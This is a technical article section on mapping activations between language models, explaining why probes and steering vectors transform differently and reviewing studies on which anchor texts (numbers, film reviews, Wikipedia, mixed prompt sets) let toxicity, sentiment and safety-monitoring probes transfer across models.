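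Another of their experiments suggests that the number of anchors isn't the main obstacle for the proposal. They fitted rotations from language models to the image-processing part of Qwen3-VL, which reads both pictures and text. Adding the mapped difference between "elephant" and "dog" to a picture of a dog, for example, should make the model report an elephant. Such substitutions worked in 80% of tests with a rotation fitted on 512 words, and in 87% with one fitted on 1,446. A thousand numbers would be an anchor set between these two sizes, so if a rotation fitted on them did much worse, the likely reason would be which directions the numbers cover.

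### Why probes and steering vectors need different formulas

A steering vector is a change to an activation. If we add v to x, the mapped vector changes from xM + b to (x + v)M + b. The difference is vM, because the shift b cancels, so the steering vector for the second model is

v → vM.

A probe computes a score from an activation instead of changing it. As we saw earlier, a map followed by a probe is equivalent to a single probe on the original vector. Here we map the second model's vector y back to the first model and apply the probe w there. The score is (yN + c) · w, so the probe for the second model is

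w → Nw,

and the constant c · w only shifts all the scores. A steering vector travels with the map from the first model to the second, while a probe needs the map from the second model back to the first.

Suppose the second model's representations match the first's, except that the first coordinate is twice as large. Then M doubles the first coordinate and N halves it. Take the direction (1, 1) and the activation (3, 1), which becomes (6, 1) in the second model.

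| | First model | Second model, right formula | Second model, wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction as a probe | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Score | 4 | 4 | 13 |
| Direction as a steering vector | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Activation after steering | (4, 2) | (8, 2) | (6.5, 2) |

The steered activation (8, 2) corresponds exactly to (4, 2). The wrong formula gives (6.5, 2), which corresponds to (3.25, 2), so it produces only a quarter of the intended change in the first coordinate. The two directions in the second model are 37 degrees apart. If the first coordinate were ten times as large instead of twice, they would be 79 degrees apart.

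The two formulas agree when the map is a rotation. The inverse of a rotation is its transpose, so N = Mᵀ and Nw = Mᵀw, which contains the same numbers as wM. A rotation doesn't stretch any axis, so there is none that one formula would enlarge and the other would shrink.

The columns of the autoencoder's E detect features, so they transform like probes and become NE. The rows of D are added to the activation, so they transform like steering vectors and become DM. J-lens vectors also transform like probes under a change of coordinates, so a linear map fitted on them is the right map for activations only if it is a rotation, possibly with uniform scaling.

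In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested both formulas on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted ridge regressions on 12,800 neutral texts and carried over directions for whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. They steered with the difference between the two classes' average activations. Their probes used the same difference but gave less weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot.

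In the table, 1 means the carried direction works as well as the receiving model's own, and 0 means a probe performs at chance or a steering vector has no effect.

| From, to and concept | Probe, right formula | Probe, wrong formula | Probe, rotation | Steering, right formula | Steering, wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen, positive review | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
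| Qwen to Llama, true answer | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Gemma to Llama, true answer | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Llama to Gemma, true answer | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Llama to Gemma, positive review | 0.86 | −0.10 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

The wrong formula did little harm to probes transferred between Llama and Qwen, but almost completely broke every probe transferred to Gemma. Steering worked better with the right formula in all 12 combinations of models and concept. A rotation transferred probes about as well as ridge regression in 10 of the 12. Sadeghi and Becker didn't test steering with a rotation.

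Carried probes kept 81 to 91% of the performance of the receiving model's own probes, while carried steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the performance of its own vectors. The probe did relatively better in 11 of the 12 combinations. Part of the difference comes from the scale, which compresses results near a perfect score. On a scale without this compression, the probe did better in nine of the 12. With only three models, this is no more than a tendency, but it means that a successful probe is weak evidence that steering will also work.

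### Pairs are free

Numerals were valuable in word translation because known translation pairs were scarce. Two language models, however, can read the same text, so every text yields a pair of vectors known to correspond.

Chen and colleagues estimate that fitting one of their maps takes about 1% of the computation needed to train a sparse autoencoder, once the activations have been stored. Researchers can also pair activations from models with different tokenizers by using the vector at each text's last token, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

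The option of fitting a map on general text seems to be a decisive objection to using numbers alone when both models are available. General text already includes numbers, so leaving out the rest removes information and saves almost no work. Sentences are as easy to pair as numbers, and they can serve as anchors without the exact meanings that numbers have, as long as both models read the same sentences.

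Someone could still fit a map on numbers to learn how much of the alignment between models the numbers determine. This would test how models organise what they represent, but it wouldn't be a practical way to align them.

### Numbers as a test of other maps

The exact structure of numbers may be more useful for checking a map than for fitting one. A researcher could fit a map on general text, apply it to the first model's number vectors and read the results with the second model's digit probes. None of the studies above tested its map this way.

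Wrong answers would be informative too. If each digit lies on a circle with ten positions, different faults in the map leave different patterns:

| Readings for the digits 0, 1, 2, …, 9 | Likely fault in the map |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, …, 2 | It turns the circle by 108 degrees |
| 0, 9, 8, …, 1 | It reflects the circle |
| All correct, but the points lie too close to the centre | It shrinks the circle |
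| No clear pattern | It loses the circle or mixes it with other directions |

Ordinary words rarely allow such a specific diagnosis. If a map sends "rain" to a point between "snow" and "storm", we can see that it is imprecise, but not in which direction it has turned or shrunk.

For a fair test, the fitting text should contain no numbers. Removing only the number tokens wouldn't be enough, because activations at later words can still carry information about an earlier number. It would be safer to leave out every passage that contains a digit, and probably those that contain number words too. Murphy and Brostow's maps nearly meet this condition, since they were fitted using only alphabetic words.

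Success on numbers would not show that a map works for ordinary words. The test would also show only whether the second model's probes can read the mapped vectors, and Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that steering is harder. A stricter test would change a number inside a calculation, as Levy and Geva did within a single model. For example, one could subtract the first model's vector for 375 from its vector for 325, map the difference into the second model, add it to that model's vector for 375 in "375 + 0 =", and check whether the answer becomes 325.

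The loss of two stitched models, as in the first table, can also be used to test a map without human judgment. Like the test with numbers, it needs no labels. It covers all kinds of text, but it gives a single figure and doesn't show what went wrong. The two tests would work well together, using the loss to measure overall quality and numbers to locate particular errors.

The test would also help to judge the original proposal, because numbers can work as anchors for words only if a single map is accurate for both. A map fitted on words that also moved numbers correctly would meet this condition, but numbers might still cover too few directions to determine that map. If the map failed on numbers, the researcher could fit another on words and numbers together. If that one also did badly on held-out words or numbers, there might be no single linear map that is accurate for both.

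### When two models can't read the same text

Pairs are easy to collect only if someone can run both models on the same inputs. A company might have stored vectors from a model it can no longer run, or it might refuse to process other people's texts. A method that needs few or no pairs would be valuable in such cases.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, try to find a rotation from the shapes of the two clouds of points alone. They scale all vectors to length 1 and start with a random rotation R. If θᵢⱼ is the angle between point i of the first model, after rotation, and point j of the second, the score is the average over all pairs of

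exp(−θᵢⱼ² / 2σ²).

With σ set to 10 degrees, a pair of points 10 degrees apart adds 0.61 to the score, and a pair 30 degrees apart adds 0.01. The score is therefore high when dense regions of one cloud lie on dense regions of the other. The method adjusts R step by step to raise the score. Because it can get stuck on a false match, the researchers run it 50 times and keep the rotation with the highest score.

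They tested it on pairs of identical image classifiers that they had trained separately. The table shows how accurately the second network classified pictures when given the first network's rotated vectors. Only the fit with pairs used anchors, which were 1,024 pictures.

| Pictures | Rotation fitted with pairs | Rotation fitted without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 96.8% | 96.6% |
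| Ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| A hundred kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | 34.5% | 31.2% |

Harder cases still need anchors. For English and French word vectors, Narayanaswamy and colleagues used a small set of translated words to choose the starting rotation and to give known pairs extra weight in the score. With very few anchors, this method found more correct translations than the other methods they tried. They didn't test activations from language models.

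Murphy and Brostow also cite *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025), which uses a non-linear method to translate text embeddings between models without any paired examples. These embeddings are vectors for whole texts and differ from a language model's activations at a particular layer.

Numbers could supply the few anchors that such methods need, much as numerals gave self-learning its starting point. If the clouds contained only numbers, some known pairs would be necessary. In the ideal pattern of a line and several circles, exchanging 0 with 999, 1 with 998 and so on flips the line and reflects each circle but leaves all distances between the numbers unchanged. A method based only on shapes therefore couldn't distinguish the correct match from the reversed one, but a single known pair, such as 7 with 7, would identify the correct one.

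It's harder to find a situation in which numbers are the best anchors available. If we have stored vectors but don't know which inputs they came from, we can't pick out the ones for numbers either. If the owners of two models are willing to exchange vectors for an agreed list of inputs, they could use a thousand common words as easily as a thousand numbers, and the words would probably cover more directions. Numbers would have a clear advantage only if the two models had no language in common and nobody had a dictionary or translated texts to connect their languages.

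## Maps fitted on one kind of text and used on another

Maps fitted on broad collections of text provide little evidence about what happens when the anchors are all alike. The most relevant evidence on the coverage problem comes from four 2026 studies, each of which fitted a map between models on one kind of text and tested it on another. None of them used only numbers as anchors.

### A map fitted on film reviews

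Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, trained three linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B and transferred them to Qwen2.5-3B. One probe detected toxic prompts, one detected jailbreaking (attempts to make a model ignore its safety training), and one separated positive film reviews from negative ones. All three used the activation at a text's last token, three quarters of the way through the model. To transfer the probes, Lee and Kondor ran both models on the same texts and fitted a ridge regression from the 3B model's activations to the coordinates the 7B model's probes use.

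They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two toxic prompts score 5 and 2, and two harmless prompts score 3 and 1. The toxic prompt scores higher in three of the four toxic-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Text used to fit the map | Toxicity | Jailbreaking | Sentiment |
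|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.596 | 0.523 | 0.966 |
| Prompts from ToxicChat | 0.902 | 0.941 | 0.871 |
| All collections together | 0.905 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| Control: receiving model has random weights | 0.580 | 0.522 | 0.511 |

The map fitted on film reviews transferred the toxicity and jailbreaking probes hardly better than the control, a map to an untrained model. This comparison is rough because the control used a somewhat different set of probes. The film-review map transferred the sentiment probe as well as a map fitted on all the text.

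The fitting text needs no labels, but Lee and Kondor explain that it has to activate the relevant directions in both models. Film reviews differ greatly in sentiment but rarely contain anything like a toxic request, so the regression can learn almost nothing from them about how one model's representation of toxicity corresponds to the other's.

The number of texts can't explain the failure, because there were 5,000 film reviews and roughly 5,100 training prompts in ToxicChat. The reviews also outnumbered the coordinates in the 3B model's vectors by more than two to one, so they probably varied at least slightly in every direction. That variation may have been too small to be useful, as with the digits on the tiny second circle. Variety seems to matter more than quantity, since as few as 100 rows from the mixed collection gave an average AUROC of 0.734 over five probes in another test.

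AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it. A map that only shrank the toxicity direction would therefore not have lowered AUROC. The scores must have reflected something other than toxicity. The toxicity probe's score may vary a little among film reviews for unrelated reasons, such as length or strong language, and the regression may have learned to predict that variation instead. Lee and Kondor don't report how much the score varied among the reviews, which would help test this explanation.

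This was also an easy case in one respect, because both models belong to the same family. A map fitted on a narrow set of anchors would probably work no better between models from different families.

### What a probe loses with part of its direction

An experiment on simulated models in the same paper shows how accuracy falls as the transfer omits more of a probe's direction. Lee and Kondor hid eight shared coordinates inside the larger vectors of two models, then transferred only the five directions that five probes could read. A new concept's direction could lie in the span of those five, at right angles to it, or anywhere in between.

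The texts in this experiment covered all eight directions, but the choice of probes removed some of them. The geometry is the same as when the anchors leave directions out and the map drops them.

If θ is the angle between a concept's direction and the directions kept, the share of the concept that survives is cos²θ. We can also predict the accuracy. A linear probe divides the space with a flat boundary, and removing part of its direction tilts the boundary by θ. If the points are spread equally in all directions, the old and new boundaries disagree about a share θ/180° of them, so

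accuracy = 1 − θ/180°.

The paper doesn't give this formula, but its results follow it closely:

| Angle θ | Share of the direction kept | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| 30° | 75% | 83.3% | 82.7% |
| 45° | 50% | 75.0% | 74.9% |
| 60° | 25% | 66.7% | 66.8% |
| 90° | 0% | 50.0% | 50.8% |

We can apply the formula to the earlier estimates that numbers span 8, 126 or 999 of the 4,096 directions. On average, a randomly chosen concept direction keeps a share of itself equal to the share of the space that numbers span. The accuracy in choosing between two equally common classes would then be about 51%, 56% and 66%, respectively. The last figure assumes that all 999 directions match perfectly between the models, which is very unlikely.

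These are illustrations rather than forecasts, because real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and the concepts researchers care about don't have random directions. A concept can also be preserved because it usually occurs with something the map does preserve.

For 18 concepts, Lee and Kondor computed the share of each probe's direction that lay within the span of 11 chosen probes. This share correlated with the probe's AUROC after transfer at 0.74 to 0.80, depending on the receiving model. But 11 of the 18 concepts defined the span, so their share was about 1 by construction. Much of the correlation may therefore reflect the difference between those 11 concepts and the other seven.

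Some concepts also departed widely from the pattern. When the researchers removed one probe at a time from a set of 13, the jailbreaking probe kept only 16% of its direction but still reached an AUROC of 0.93, apparently because other probes for harmful content also detected jailbreaking. The probe for privacy violations kept 21%, and its AUROC fell to about 0.46.

Before fitting any map, a researcher could make a similar check for numbers, using only one model, by computing how much of a probe's direction lies within the span of the number vectors. A low share would be a warning, but a high share wouldn't guarantee success, because the second model might arrange those directions differently.

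### Wikipedia does better

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, report a more encouraging result. They used embedding models from OpenAI, Google and others, which turn a whole text into one vector. For each pair of models, they trained a classifier on one model's vectors, then applied it to the other model's vectors after transforming them with an affine map. They fitted the map on text unrelated to the classifier's task, taken from Wikipedia and the film website IMDB.

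The table gives the percentage of texts classified correctly, as a range over three pairs of models. The tasks were to determine the type of a question (TREC), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), the category of an encyclopedia entry (DBpedia) and the topic of a news story (AG News).

| Task | Guessing | Classifier's own model | Map fitted on unrelated text | Same, plus 128 texts from the task |
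|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 17 | 95.4–96.6 | 57.6–65.6 | 81.0–87.4 |
| MNLI | 33 | 62.4–77.6 | 44.5–64.0 | 48.9–72.9 |
| DBpedia | 7 | 99.1–99.2 | 53.5–79.6 | 94.1–96.5 |
| AG News | 25 | 92.1–93.4 | 71.4–85.9 | 88.2–89.2 |

Gorbett and Jana write that the map recovers most of the accuracy, and conclude that the relation between two models' outputs is largely independent of the task. "Most" is a fair description of the average, but individual results range from 54% to 103% of the classifier's accuracy with its own model.

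The losses look larger when the comparison is with maps fitted on each task's own training text. For the same three pairs of models, those maps reached 94.0 to 96.6% on TREC, 98.6 to 98.9% on DBpedia and 91.6 to 92.4% on AG News. A good linear map therefore existed for each task, but fitting on unrelated text didn't produce it. On TREC, the maps fitted on unrelated text scored about 30 to 37 points lower. The study supports the claim that unrelated text can determine much of a map, but it is also further evidence that the choice of text matters.

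Accuracy on DBpedia fell by 20 to 46 points, even though its entries come from Wikipedia and the fitting text should have included plenty of similar material. A simple lack of coverage therefore doesn't explain the drop. DBpedia has 14 categories, so small errors may often push an entry into the wrong one. The map may also have a constant error, because the best shift b for one kind of text may be slightly wrong for another. This would move every text towards the same few categories. Adding 64 texts from the task raised accuracy to between 89.3 and 93.6%, so correcting most of the problem took little data.

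### Reconciling the two results

The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | Qwen probes | Embedding classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting text | Film reviews only | Wikipedia and IMDB |
| Vectors | Last token, three quarters of the way through | Finished vector for a whole text |
| Property tested | Toxicity, jailbreaking, sentiment | Question type, inference, category, topic |
| Measure | AUROC | Accuracy of a fixed classifier |

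The text used for fitting is probably the most important difference. Wikipedia covers crime, medicine, sport and most other subjects, so it varies along many more directions than film reviews do. If this explains the results, the film-review result is the better guide to how maps fitted on numbers will perform, because a list of numbers is even narrower than film reviews.

Two embedding models may be easier to align than the inner layers of two chat models, because companies train embedding models to give similar vectors to texts with similar content. Layer depth also mattered when Lee and Kondor used broad text to transfer probes from Qwen2.5-7B to Mistral 7B. Probes from the last layer had an average AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.59 to 0.63 for probes from a quarter of the way through.

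Gorbett and Jana argue that linear alignment appears only in the last one or two layers. They fitted maps from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama 3 8B at several depths and used Llama's output head, the part that scores possible next tokens, to answer exam questions from the mapped vectors. Accuracy was 70% at the last layer and 0% at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers.

Their description suggests that the mapped vectors went straight to the output head, skipping Llama's remaining layers. If so, the test would be biased against middle layers, because the head isn't designed to take vectors from those layers, whichever model they come from. Murphy and Brostow's steering vectors worked after being mapped linearly between the middle layers of models from different families. The sweep is therefore weak evidence that middle layers can't be aligned, though the last layers may well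 be easier to align.

A difference between the tasks could favour the embedding models. Topic affects much of a text's vocabulary, so most collections of text vary in topic. Toxicity is rarer, and a collection can contain almost none.

The choice of measure has the opposite effect. A constant error lowers a fixed classifier's accuracy but doesn't change AUROC, so it could explain part of the loss in the embedding experiment, which is measured by accuracy, but none of the loss on toxicity, which is measured by AUROC.

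A researcher could separate these explanations by repeating the Qwen experiment with Wikipedia as the fitting text and everything else unchanged. If the toxicity probe then worked, it probably failed originally because film reviews are too narrow. If it still failed, the next step would be to change the layer.

### From prose to mathematical notation

The work of Gabriel and colleagues is more relevant to numbers. They fitted their common space for the final layers of five small models on short texts from eight categories of English prose, then tested it on other kinds of text. For each new text, they took one model's vector and found the closest match among another model's vectors for ten texts of the same kind. A random choice would be right 10% of the time.

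| Kind of text | Share matched correctly |
|---|---|
| Commands | 0.90 |
| Plain lists | 0.90 |
| Prose with many numbers | 0.81 |
| Mathematical expressions | 0.30 |
| Notation with many symbols and fewer numbers | 0.24 |

Commands and lists look different from the prose used for fitting, but they consist of ordinary words. Numbers inside ordinary sentences did little harm. The space worked badly only for notation, so Gabriel and colleagues placed the boundary between everyday vocabulary and unusual symbols.

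The rotation may have reached 0.81 by aligning the words rather than the numbers, because each text's vector was an average over all its tokens. In a sentence about a town's population in 1987, for example, "town" and "population" might be enough to match it to its counterpart. A stricter test would use ten sentences that differ only in their numbers.

The low figures for notation are also ambiguous. Ten mathematical expressions may resemble each other more than ten commands do, which would make the right one harder to find even with a good map. Ruling this out would require refitting the space with some mathematical expressions included.

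Gabriel and colleagues added at most 80 short texts to the fit, drawn from code and languages other than English, two categories that had also transferred badly. Accuracy on held-out texts from these categories rose from 0.45 to 0.84, while accuracy on the original eight categories fell from 0.92 to 0.90. The models therefore already represented code and other languages in compatible ways, but the earlier map didn't capture this because it was fitted only on English prose.

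This is the clearest evidence here that missing coverage can cause such a failure and that a little varied text can largely correct it. If the same holds for numbers, adding a few dozen ordinary sentences to a list of numbers might help much more than adding hundreds more numbers.

The study is small. The five models have between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote only ten texts of each new kind. Comparing many pairs of models doesn't make up for having so few texts, because every pair was tested on the same ten. The gap between 0.81 and 0.30 is probably real, but the difference between 0.30 and 0.24 is too small to interpret.

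### Mixing two sets of anchors

If narrow anchors are the problem, one remedy is to draw them from both kinds of text. Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, using probes that flag unsafe answers. They used relative representations with prompts as anchors, but joined the activations from all of a model's layers into one long vector and recorded angles instead of cosines. They trained a probe on these angles in one model and applied it unchanged to another.

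The researchers used two collections of prompts, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat (called ToxicChat in the Qwen experiment). Probes trained on BeaverTails did worse on Toxic-chat than probes trained on Toxic-chat did on BeaverTails. The anchors came from the training collection, and Toxic-chat prompts were on average slightly farther from their nearest BeaverTails anchor (69.3 degrees) than BeaverTails prompts were from their nearest Toxic-chat anchor (67.7 degrees). This suggested that poor anchor coverage caused the difference in performance, so the researchers took half of the anchors from each collection.

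The table gives the AUROC when both the model and the collection changed. The calibrated columns use the probe that worked best on the other models available for training, and the remaining columns average over all probes.

| Trained on, used on | Anchors from one collection | Mixed anchors | Calibrated, one collection | Calibrated, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, Toxic-chat | 0.610 | 0.646 | 0.707 | 0.704 |
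| Toxic-chat, BeaverTails | 0.706 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 0.703 |

Without calibration, mixing the anchors shrank the gap between the two directions from 0.096 to 0.019. The weaker direction improved, but the stronger one got worse, and the average hardly changed. With calibration, the average fell from 0.750 to 0.704. That drop is uncertain, since the individual figures have standard errors of up to 0.051.

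Mixing anchors improved one practical measure. When a probe was allowed to wrongly flag 10% of safe answers, the share of unsafe answers it caught in the weaker direction rose from 17.9% to 28.7%, or from 24.9% to 35.5% with calibration. Mixing therefore changed where the probes failed but did not improve them on every measure.

Anchor coverage was probably not the main problem here. Ordinary probes, which use no anchors, showed the same imbalance when moved between collections within one model, with an AUROC of 0.727 from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and 0.839 in the other direction. A probe trained on BeaverTails seems to learn a rule that suits Toxic-chat poorly, and better anchors can't correct that rule. The result is therefore weaker evidence against mixed anchors than it first appears.

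Another test by Bakker and Louizos bears on the claim that numbers make good anchors because their meanings are exact. They hid which anchor was which in one model and tried to match the two models' lists using only the distances between anchors. They matched just 20.7% correctly, yet the probes still had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.832 when all the pairs were known. Many of the wrong matches were presumably between similar prompts. The loss was much larger for models from different families on Toxic-chat, where AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.688. Exact counterparts help, but a fairly varied set of anchors can sometimes make up for many imperfect matches.

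### The direction nobody has tested

All the main tests above go from one kind of prose to another, such as from film reviews to toxic prompts, or from prose to notation and code. None goes from numbers to prose, which is what the proposal requires.

Transfer between two kinds of text can work better in one direction than the other, so we can't infer the result in one direction from the result in the other. In the Qwen experiment, a map fitted on film reviews was nearly useless for the toxicity probe, but one fitted on ToxicChat prompts transferred the sentiment probe fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.871. The prompts probably vary in both tone and toxicity, while the reviews vary mainly in tone. By the same reasoning, a map fitted on prose that contains some numbers could work better on numbers than a map fitted on a bare list of numbers would on prose.

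Bakker and Louizos come closest to testing a map fitted on text heavy in notation and used on ordinary prose. Their probes predict whether a model will solve a mathematical problem, and their anchors were 300 problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions with a lot of notation. When they moved a calibrated probe to another model, its AUROC was 0.780 on MATH and 0.705 on GSM8K, a collection of everyday word problems. Anchors full of notation can therefore still be of some use for text that has less of it. But MATH problems also contain English sentences, and the probe predicted success at mathematics in both cases, so the result is weak evidence about whether numbers alone could transfer a concept such as toxicity.
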